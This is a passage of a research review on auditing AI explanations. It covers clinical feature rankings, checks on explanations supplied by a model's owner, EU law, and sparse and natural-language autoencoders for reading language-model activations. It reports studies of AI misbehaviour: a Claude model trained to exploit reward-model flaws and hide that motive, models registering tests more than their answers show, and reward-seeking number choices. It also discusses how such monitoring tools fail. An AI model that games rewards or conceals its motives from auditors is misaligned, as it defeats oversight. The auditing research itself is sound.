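Giovanni Cinà and colleagues took the other side in a 2025 article, *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. Fan and colleagues cite it and concede that explanations may not always provide immediately useful insights, but they insist that highly ranked features must at least affect the model's output. The COVID-19 study provides some of the best evidence that healthcare needs explainable AI. DeGrave and colleagues want explanations to be required before clinical use, because a model can pass a test at a new hospital by using a shortcut that is also present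 at the training hospital.

Careful testing at several hospitals would have caught the pneumonia model's problem and much of what was wrong with the COVID-19 detectors, but not the detectors' use of patients' positions. Much of the disagreement also depends on who receives the explanation. The clinicians in Jabbour's trial could only look at it and decide whether to believe it, while DeGrave and colleagues could edit the X-ray and run the network again.

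## Can an auditor verify explanations supplied by a model's owner?

Suppose the company behind the mortality model keeps the model secret but supplies a predicted risk and a ranked list of words for each patient. The auditor can't run the model, so can't delete words or randomise weights. The company would rather show "vasopressin" than "morgue" at the top of a list, and owners can supply explanations that misrepresent their models. The auditor can only check the records, predictions and explanations against one another.

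Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, prove that verifying an owner's explanations can require an impossibly large amount of data. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, show that one explained prediction is sometimes enough to complete an audit. The two results rest on different assumptions.

### Checking an explanation against similar patients

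In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's framework, the model's owner explains each output by giving a region around the input and a simple rule that should match the model throughout that region. For example, the owner might claim that patients whose notes mention both pressors and acidosis are high-risk. A gradient corresponds to a linear rule inside a small ball around the patient, although a ranked list of features doesn't give the ball's size. SHAP doesn't fit the framework because its scores don't imply a particular region or rule.

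The auditor receives a random sample of patients, with the model's yes-or-no decision and the explanation for each. To check one explanation, the auditor finds the other patients in the region where it applies and counts how often its rule contradicts the model. If the rule predicts high risk for all 40 patients in the region and the model calls 6 of them low-risk, the estimated error is 15%. The auditor sets a tolerance γ and estimates the share of all explanations whose error is at least γ.

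This requires several patients in the same region. Let λ be the share of the population that falls in the smallest region the owner uses. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of patients that suffices is

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

where ε₁ is the relative error the auditor accepts in γ, and ε₂ is the error the auditor accepts in the final share. With γ and ε₁ at 0.1 and ε₂ at 0.01, the formula gives about a million patients if the smallest region holds 1% of the population. If it holds one person in a million, the answer is 10 billion.

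A cleverer procedure can't avoid this. For every procedure, there are a model and a set of explanations for which it gives an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time, unless the sample is larger than

c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, this also grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. It is a worst-case result, so a particular company's explanations may be easier to check.

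### Why many features make the regions small

The number of features affects both formulas only through λ. If the features are independent and a region covers the middle half of the population on each one, the region contains a quarter of patients when there are two features and about one in a thousand when there are ten. The table gives the expected number of patients in the region from a sample of 10,000.

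| Number of features | Region covers the middle 50% on each feature | Region covers the middle 90% on each feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 8,100 |
| 10 | 10 | 3,487 |
| 25 | 0.0003 | 718 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.3 |

Real features are correlated, which usually makes the drop less steep. A region also doesn't have to restrict every feature. The rule about "pressors" and "acidosis" restricts two words and ignores the other 70,999, so it could easily cover 2% of patients. The Anchors method searches for such rules, under which the model's decision stays nearly constant. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check them on tables with few features.

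Gradients can be much worse. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one label to the middle sphere and another to the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 25 features, that limit is about one point in 280 billion. A linear model's gradient, by contrast, holds everywhere. Someone who receives only a ranked list can't tell which case applies.

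Passing the check would not prove an explanation right either. For example, the model that uses a patient's lactate from the laboratory field ignores the identical ward field. If the owner said it used the ward field, that explanation would still match every prediction, because the two fields never differ in real records. Checking more patients' records would not expose the error, but one query with an edited ward value could.

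### When one explanation is enough

In XAudit, the auditor can make such edits because they choose every input. Yadav and colleagues also assume that the owner answers truthfully and that the auditor knows the model's type. The auditor wants to know whether changing one particular feature alone can ever change the decision.

Suppose a linear model calls a patient high-risk if 2z₁ + z₂ is above 4. The auditor knows the model is linear but doesn't know its coefficients, and suspects that it uses z₃, the patient's preferred language. The auditor submits (3, 3, 5) and the model returns "high risk". The owner adds a counterfactual explanation, which is the closest input at which the decision changes, here (1, 2, 5). The two inputs differ by (2, 1, 0). For a linear classifier this difference is always proportional to the coefficients, so z₃ has a coefficient of zero and the suspicion was wrong.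 One query is enough for any number of features, and it also reveals their full ranking.

Other explanations help less. With the least helpful anchors, the number of queries still grows in proportion to the number of features, as it does without explanations. In an experiment on income data, though, typical anchors cut the number of queries by more than half. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path that leads to each decision as the explanation. On credit-default data, auditing a tree of 1,030 nodes this way took 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing.

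Random testing means changing the suspect feature in randomly chosen inputs until a decision changes. It doesn't require explanations or knowledge of the model's type. If changing the preferred language alters the decision for 1% of inputs, about 300 pairs of queries will include at least one such change with 95% probability. The auditor needs the same number of pairs whether the model has 10 features or 71,001, because the auditor changes only one of them.

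Yadav and colleagues also consider an owner whose predictions are right but whose explanations may be false. An anchor comes with a stated precision, the share of its region that gets the same decision. Checking that precision to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,000 queries by the bound they use. An auditor who expects false explanations should therefore ignore the anchors and test the feature directly. If the owner's predictions don't come from the deployed model either, no set of queries is certain to reveal the substitution. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the owner could give the model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries.

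### The assumptions behind the two answers

| | Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg | XAudit |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | may be false | truthful |
| Inputs | a random sample of the population | chosen by the auditor |
| Type of model | unknown | known |
| Question | do the explanations match the model in general? | can one feature change the decision? |

The choice of inputs matters at least as much as honesty, the most obvious difference. The query count above, 18,000, doesn't depend on the number of features, because the auditor generates inputs inside the region instead of waiting for patients who fall in it. To do this, the auditor needs to know what realistic patients in that region look like.

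How much an explanation tells an auditor also depends on what the auditor knows about the type of model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models the owner might have. They measure complexity by how well the models in a set can fit random labels. If the model could be any differentiable function, even a truthful gradient isn't informative, because the function could do almost anything a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if the auditor knows the model's slopes and curvature are small. A linear model has no curvature, which is why one explanation was enough in the example.

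Günther and colleagues conclude that without such guarantees an explanation gives no tangible information about the model. This conclusion is too strong for an auditor who wants only the slope for one patient, since a truthful gradient gives that slope. It is a fair objection to reading the gradient as a description of how the model treats other patients.

### What more access lets the auditor check

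An auditor who can query the model can test the words on the owner's list, but should also test words that aren't on it. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines this problem in language models that report which factors influenced their answers. If the choice of checks depends on the report, leaving a factor out can be advantageous. Reserving a small share of the checks for factors chosen independently of the report removes that incentive without raising the total number of checks. An auditor with time to test 20 deletions might use 15 for words on the owner's list and 5 for other words.

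An auditor can also query the model instead of relying on the owner's explanations. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models on data from stroke patients, with 25 input variables, and planted one flaw, such as a reversed risk factor, in each of 24 copies. GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written to look for the same kinds of flaw found all 24. The flaws were large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to report, so an unannounced flaw might be harder to find. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of those that a program could check, 60% failed a test chosen in advance, mostly because they were real but too small to pass.

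Access to the weights added little in that study. For two networks without planted flaws, the model's written approximation explained 95.1% of the variation in the output with the weights and 94.7% without them. But for a model with 71,001 words, the weights make it practical to recompute the whole gradient ranking and compare it with the company's. The auditor also needs the company's text processing, word weights and pooling rule. The auditor can check that the weights belong to the deployed model by running the same records through the supplied copy and the deployed model and comparing the predictions.

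An auditor can't verify a reconstruction-error ranking through queries alone, because the check requires the decoder or the means to train a new one. With the training data and code, the auditor can also check the dates of the notes and test whether a ranking holds after retraining.

Cryptography can let an auditor check how an explanation was computed without seeing the model's weights. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the owner publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the weights without revealing them. Each explanation comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the owner computed it from those weights by the agreed method, a version of LIME. For small neural networks and standard LIME, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and verifying it 0.12 seconds. The proof rules out a made-up explanation, but it doesn't make LIME more accurate.

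*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) applies a related idea to statistical claims, such as the share of generated test cases that a model gets right. The owner performs on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor on the order of 1/g, where g is the gap the auditor needs to detect. For a gap of one percentage point, that is roughly 10,000 evaluations for the owner and 100 for the auditor, ignoring constant factors.

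### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has two articles on explaining high-risk systems. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text as of July 2026, requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must be correct and complete and, "where applicable", describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article does not mention feature rankings or give outside auditors a right to access the model.

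Article 13 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. According to the National Law Review, Annex III includes employment, education and credit assessment, and the product group includes medical devices.

Caraker and colleagues argue that Article 13 requires providers to disclose unstable rankings. They cite the clause on circumstances that affect accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but retraining can reverse a ranking without changing accuracy. The next clause, on foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, fits their argument better, but it would apply only if using the system with an unstable ranking could lead to such a risk.

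The European Commission's *Article 86* applies when a deployer relies on an Annex III system for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The person affected has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Critical infrastructure is exempt, and a model regulated only as a medical device falls outside the article. Günther and colleagues doubt that current local explanations would satisfy the article. The article doesn't require a feature ranking, and a deployer could describe the main elements of a decision without one.

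The 2026 regulation did not postpone Article 86, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 applies. But it exempts high-risk systems on the market before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts most systems in use in December 2026 from Article 86 as well. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

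In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning medical devices. These non-binding principles advise developers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when available. US federal law also exempts some clinical advice software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. Neither the principles nor this condition calls for a feature ranking.

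The 2026 EU regulation goes further on access than on explanations. It lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them. The Office can also appoint outside auditors and fine companies for misleading answers. These powers cover only the systems the AI Office supervises, such as those built into very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most others, including most medical devices.

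## Does low reconstruction error show that an account of a language model's activations is right?

An auditor can list a clinical model's input features and rank them. But much of what an auditor wants to know about a language model, such as whether it treats a conversation as a test, doesn't correspond to any one word of the input. The evidence may be in the model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, each activation has 3,584 unlabeled numbers.

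Two kinds of autoencoder turn an activation into something a person can read. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes it as a short list of latents, which are entries in a learned dictionary. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes it in a few short passages of English. Developers train both to rebuild the activation from the description, and they treat a small error as some evidence that the description is right.

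The clinical ranking gave each word its own reconstruction error. For a language model, the error is instead the sum of the differences across all 3,584 numbers, so the whole description gets one score. If an NLA's description makes nine claims, that score doesn't show which of them are true.

### Rebuilding an activation from a few latents

An SAE encodes an activation h as a list of latent strengths z, and then rebuilds it as ĥ:

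z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the constant vectors b and c. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, so ĥ is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero.

The dictionary usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, and aimed for 80 or 160 active latents at a time. Researchers use such large dictionaries because they suspect that language models store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving the concepts overlapping directions.

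With so many latents, there are endless ways to rebuild any activation, so training has to limit how many are active. A common method is to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × penalty

Here ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences, the penalty is either the sum of the strengths or the number of active latents, and λ is the penalty's weight. TopK SAEs need no penalty because they keep only the k largest strengths. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and set any strength below it to zero.

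Two different descriptions of an activation can both reconstruct it perfectly, so low error doesn't show which one is right. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary has three latents. "French" points along (1, 0), "medical" along (0, 1), and "French medical text" along (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3 for "French" and 4 for "medical" rebuild the activation exactly, and so does a strength of 5 for "French medical text" alone. The sparsity penalty is lower for the single latent, but that doesn't show that the model treats French medical text as one concept instead of two.

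### What the error leaves out

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus the normalised error for the whole vector:

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, and an FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

SAEs can systematically miss certain directions in a model's activations, so an auditor can't dismiss the unexplained part as random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear regression from the activation to the error vector h − ĥ for SAEs on three open models. On new activations, the regression predicted about half of the variation in the error, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE.

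Larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. As the SAEs grew, the part of the error that the regression could not predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers of two Gemma models, so a larger SAE may never remove it.

The missing part also affects the model's predictions. To measure this, researchers replace the activation with ĥ mid-computation and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Engels and colleagues added either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error back to ĥ, and each part improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. They also report that Wes Gurnee found SAE errors damaged predictions more than random changes of the same size, but that later researchers found no such gap when they compared SAE errors with changes along the difference between two real activations.

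FVE is a poor guide to this damage. He and colleagues found that, with the dictionary size fixed, allowing more active latents hardly changed the FVE but generally brought the model's predictions closer to normal. SAEs for the first two layers preserved most of the model's performance and those for the next few preserved much less, although the FVE was substantial throughout.

### Do the latents match the model's concepts?

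Nobody has a list of the concepts a real language model uses, so researchers have tested SAEs on artificial activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built such activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct numbers of total and active latents.

When some directions were much more common than others, as researchers expect in real models, all four types reached an FVE of 0.71, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and TopK recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most common, probably for the same reason that autoencoders miss rare words in patient notes. A hidden fault may involve a concept that is seldom active, so an auditor could miss it.

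Rarity doesn't fully explain why directions are missed, though. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types recovered almost none, with an FVE of about 0.67.

Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations to compare ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns stayed at or near their random starting values.

| Test | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
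|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a written label predicts when a latent is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single latents track known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely editing latents changes the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some of these baselines were not fully random. In one version, training could move each direction as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) At that limit, a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with some other direction that training favours, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This version could therefore learn a good deal. Even so, the tests barely distinguish such a dictionary from a fully trained one, which is a problem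 for the tests.

Retraining an SAE with a different random seed changes the features it learns, much as retraining changes clinical rankings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the same activations from Llama 3 8B. SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their latents.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2, an older and smaller model, to see which latents reappear. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between.

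Removing the unstable latents hardly affected the FVE or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Yet the unstable latents of different SAEs covered much the same region of activation space. In the example above, another seed might replace "French" and "medical" with two other directions in the same plane that reconstruct (3, 4) equally well. An auditor who finds a suspicious latent should therefore retrain the SAE with a different seed and check whether the latent comes back. If it doesn't, its name may be an artifact of the seed, even if the model uses that region.

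### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used English text in place of the dictionary in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). They froze the weights of the language model they wanted to study, called the target model, and trained two copies of it as the two halves of an autoencoder.

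One copy becomes the verbaliser. It receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, which replaces one token's vector in the prompt. It then writes four or five short passages.

The other copy becomes the reconstructor, which keeps only the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation. Its input is the description, without the original text. A learned linear map plus a constant turns the reconstructor's own activation at the last token into ĥ, the reconstruction of the target's activation.

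Starting from copies of the target model doesn't work. The target never received a mid-layer activation as an input token during training, so the verbaliser writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with supervised training. They cut text off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the summaries. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

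The next stage of training uses reinforcement learning, because the reconstruction error can't be backpropagated through a choice of words. The verbaliser writes descriptions and receives a higher reward when the resulting reconstruction has a smaller squared error. The reward doesn't depend on whether the description is true. Training makes highly rewarded descriptions more likely, while a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from its initial style. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to map the new descriptions to their activations. NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

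### What auditors have found with the descriptions

The descriptions have proved useful anyway. In one experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Automated auditors then tried to discover this motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

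Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAEs did not reliably help these auditors. They also trained NLAs on a later layer. The descriptions from that layer included some of the model's odd habits but never reward models, so an auditor who had picked it would probably have missed the motive.

NLAs also suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 registers that it is in a test more often than its answers show. Anthropic reports signs of this on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. The researchers sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The 26% is therefore useful for comparing sets of transcripts, but it isn't the probability that the model assigns to being in a test.

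Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning while the FVE rose. If better reconstruction made descriptions truer, the rate should have fallen. The NLA for Opus 4.6 also had a lower FVE than the other two NLAs, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained information the researchers expected. That comparison is rough because the target models differ.

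Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The researchers also deleted single claims and measured the reconstruction error again. On average, removing a true claim raised the error more than removing a false one, but the results were too noisy to check individual claims.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the verbaliser might infer things that the activation doesn't contain, because it is a full language model. SAEs probably have less scope for this because they are much simpler. NLAs also take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

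### True accounts against nearly identical false ones

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether low reconstruction error identifies true descriptions. The study used a released natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The autoencoder's reconstructor turned two competing accounts of an activation into vectors, and the study selected the account whose vector was closer to the real activation.

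The correct account won all 320 comparisons against accounts of activations from other conversations. It won only 56% to 64% of comparisons against altered copies of itself with one, two or four false claims, where guessing would give 50%. With one false claim, it won 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the judge may have done no better than guessing.

In one conversation, the user was asking about trademark compliance according to the NLA's account, and about copyright according to the altered account. The judge rarely detects such a change because the reconstruction is typically about 22 degrees away from the true activation to begin with, and changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. The new error is roughly √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 degrees, so the false claim increases the error by 0.06 degrees. Lightly rewording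 an account while keeping every claim the same increases it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much.

The experiment may make the judge look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original account is true, but NLAs often get details wrong. If the conversation was about neither trademarks nor copyright, the edit replaced one false claim with another, and even a perfect judge would have had to guess. The study also used a single NLA and tested only claims checkable against the conversation, which excludes claims about what the model plans or intends. On the other hand, the judge could compare each account with the real activation, which a human reader can't do.

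In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reached a similar conclusion by changing single claims in an NLA's descriptions, again for Qwen2.5-7B, and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. Overall reconstruction was good, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it depended on only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims tested. The true share is probably higher, because in a control experiment the method detected only 28% of the time a topic that the activation was known to contain. A rough correction for this raises the share to only about 7%.

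Much of the detail may never have been in the activation. Dingeto also trained probes, simple classifiers that each predict one fact from an activation, and they were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic.

A different failure occurred with artificial data whose contents were known. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor mostly could not use that wording. Denamganaï looked for such codes in the released NLA by having another model paraphrase the accounts, and found little sign of them. The typical paraphrase moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting an account from another conversation did. Private codes may therefore be mainly a problem of small artificial systems.

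The summaries used at the start of training also affect how truthful an NLA's descriptions are, even when they barely change the FVE. Researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in these summaries. Claude wrote ordinary summaries for one and deliberately false ones for the other. After reinforcement learning, the FVE was 0.70 with ordinary summaries and 0.68 with false ones. Claude then checked the descriptions' claims against the text and judged 7.6% of them true for the NLA that started with ordinary summaries, down from 21% before reinforcement learning, and 0.7% true for the other.

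The false summaries still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough to reconstruct much of the activation. Both NLAs made far more false claims than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, so these percentages don't carry over to larger systems. But the near-tie in FVE shows that the score can be a weak indicator of whether the summaries are true.

### Identifying a state and saying what it does

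Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it is right about what the activation does. They imagine a state described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor. If the description instead said that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector, regardless of which purpose was real.

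They conclude that the score is completely insensitive to the part of a description that says what a state does. This is too strong if it means that such wording never affects the score, since they accept that changing it can move the reconstruction. Their objection is that the score depends on this movement and not on whether the wording is true. A low error is still some evidence for a description as a whole, especially for its general subject, but it is very weak evidence for any single claim about what the model is doing.

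Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that low reconstruction error shows a description is right. They advise treating descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice fails where auditors most need it. If a deployed model has a hidden goal, nobody has a record of that goal to compare with the description.

### Checks from outside the autoencoder

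An auditor can still check whether changing the activation changes the model's behaviour as the description predicts. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's real activation. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and it produced the intended rhyme about half the time.

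That edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, though another experiment makes this explanation less plausible. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. But the result was fragile and did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld add that the experiment shows that a state affects the choice of number, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. It could equally be a representation of the instructions.

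The evidence on test awareness has the same gap. The NLA measure fell when researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and it rose when they pushed the activations towards those of a model told it was being tested. But a state that represented only artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting could have changed in the same way.

Training data provided firmer evidence in another case. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some that paired translated prompts with answers still in the original language. Anyone with access to the data can check these examples without relying on the NLA.

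Researchers can also test NLAs on questions about the model that have known answers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions in which a symbol marked a wrong option. When the model answered wrongly, they ran it again without the symbol to find out whether the symbol had caused the mistake. They then checked whether another model could tell from the NLA's description if the symbol was the cause. This test partly answers Šekrst and Geld, because it tests a claim about the model's behaviour and not only about the text.

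The descriptions can also contain information that the model doesn't report when asked. Qwen3-8B had to name the native language of an essay's writer, the age group of a blogger, or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself.

Bazzani and Mossing improved the NLA by giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers and from earlier positions in the text. For the last 50 rounds of training, they also rewarded claims that a language model judged true and penalised those it judged false. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. In an earlier attempt, they had rewarded truth throughout training, and the descriptions became vague. The changes did not help determine whether the symbol had caused a mistake.

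During training, accuracy at identifying both a book's period and the mathematical technique the model might have used rose early and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. A developer who chose the version with the lowest reconstruction error would therefore have chosen one that was less accurate on both tasks than earlier versions.

Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead of the NLA. During the target's training, extra linear classifiers push it to keep chosen content readable in its activations. Dingeto tested this on Pythia-160M, a very small language model, and then trained a separate probe to check the verbaliser's claims. The probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. Dingeto then edited descriptions to make false claims but still reconstruct well. The probe still detected the false claims with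 an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 for a probe on the ordinary model.

The verbaliser stated the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, so the probe was the reliable part. The method also requires the developer to choose the content in advance and have labels for it. That might work for facts about the text, but developers won't have labels for a goal they don't know the model has.

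For a finished model, Šekrst and Geld suggest a check that takes less work and uses the NLA's reconstructor. The auditor edits the part of a description about what a state does, then compares the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. If the reconstructions are the same, the auditor marks the claim as unverified. If they differ, the auditor adds the difference to the model's activation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the claim is right. To test a claim that the model is concealing an error, the auditor might edit the description to say that the model is about to report the error, and count how often it then does.

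## Do gradient rankings find what drives a language model's output?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may describe one activation with 80 active latents, and its reconstruction error doesn't show which of them affect the model's answer. Gradients can be used to estimate those effects. The slope calculation that ranks the words in a patient's notes can also score thousands of a language model's internal parts at once. In the best controlled test so far, gradient rankings of the input helped an auditor predict a model's decisions, but gradient rankings of SAE latents didn't.

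### From words to latents

Tokens are discrete, so they can't change by a small amount, but a language model first turns each token into a vector of numbers, and the output has a slope with respect to each number. One common score for a token is the length of the vector of these slopes, called the gradient. The output is usually a logit, the score the model computes before it turns scores into probabilities.

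To score internal parts, the auditor stops the backward pass at the layer of interest. The result is a gradient vector gₜ for each position t in the text, with one entry for each number in the activation. An SAE's decoder is linear, so the last step of the chain rule is short. If latent j has strength zₜⱼ at position t and its decoder direction is dⱼ, it contributes zₜⱼdⱼ to the rebuilt activation. Its score is

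Aⱼ = Σₜ zₜⱼ × (gₜ · dⱼ)

where gₜ · dⱼ is the inner product of the two vectors. This is gradient times input, with a latent in place of a word. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, use it to rank the latents of a model that reads hospital discharge notes.

Suppose a latent is active at one position with strength 3, and the inner product there is 0.2. Its score is 0.6, so the formula predicts that removing the latent will lower the logit by 0.6. If the latent is also active at another position with strength 1 and an inner product of −0.1, its total score falls to 0.5.

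Measuring the effect exactly takes a separate forward pass for each latent, and Mu and Chen's dictionaries each have at least 8,192 latents. The formula takes one forward and one backward pass for all of them. Scoring all 7,568 test notes took about six minutes on one GPU.

### Why removing the latent can give a different result

The prediction of 0.6 assumes that the slope stays at 0.2 from strength 3 down to 0. If the slope is 0.2 above strength 2 but 0.5 below it, removing the latent lowers the logit by 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2, twice the prediction. If the effect has saturated, so that the slope at strength 3 is zero, the predicted change is zero even though the real change can be large.

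Later parts of the network can also compensate for a change, which researchers call self-repair. Fan and colleagues say this is one reason integrated gradients and DeepLIFT can underestimate the importance of parts of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer's attention weights over the tokens add up to one. If two tokens carry the same information and one is removed, the weight can shift to the other and the output may hardly change. In their clinical benchmark, DeepLIFT did worse than a random ranking three times, each time on a model with attention.

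Self-repair also affects removal tests. When two tokens are redundant, removing either one alone has little effect, so both look unimportant, yet removing both would change the answer. A gradient score that agrees with a removal test therefore approximates that test well, but the test may still miss a redundant part.

Mu and Chen compared their scores with the exact effects of removing individual latents, testing about 180 latents in each of 30 notes. The rank correlation averaged 0.976, but the errors averaged 38% of the size of the true changes, so the order was much more reliable than the amounts. They tested only the latents that were most active or had the highest scores, so they could have missed a latent with a low score but a large effect. Their model is also a small encoder, and their published rankings come from a layer near its top, where little computation remains to make a latent's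 effect on the output nonlinear.

### Patching one prompt into another

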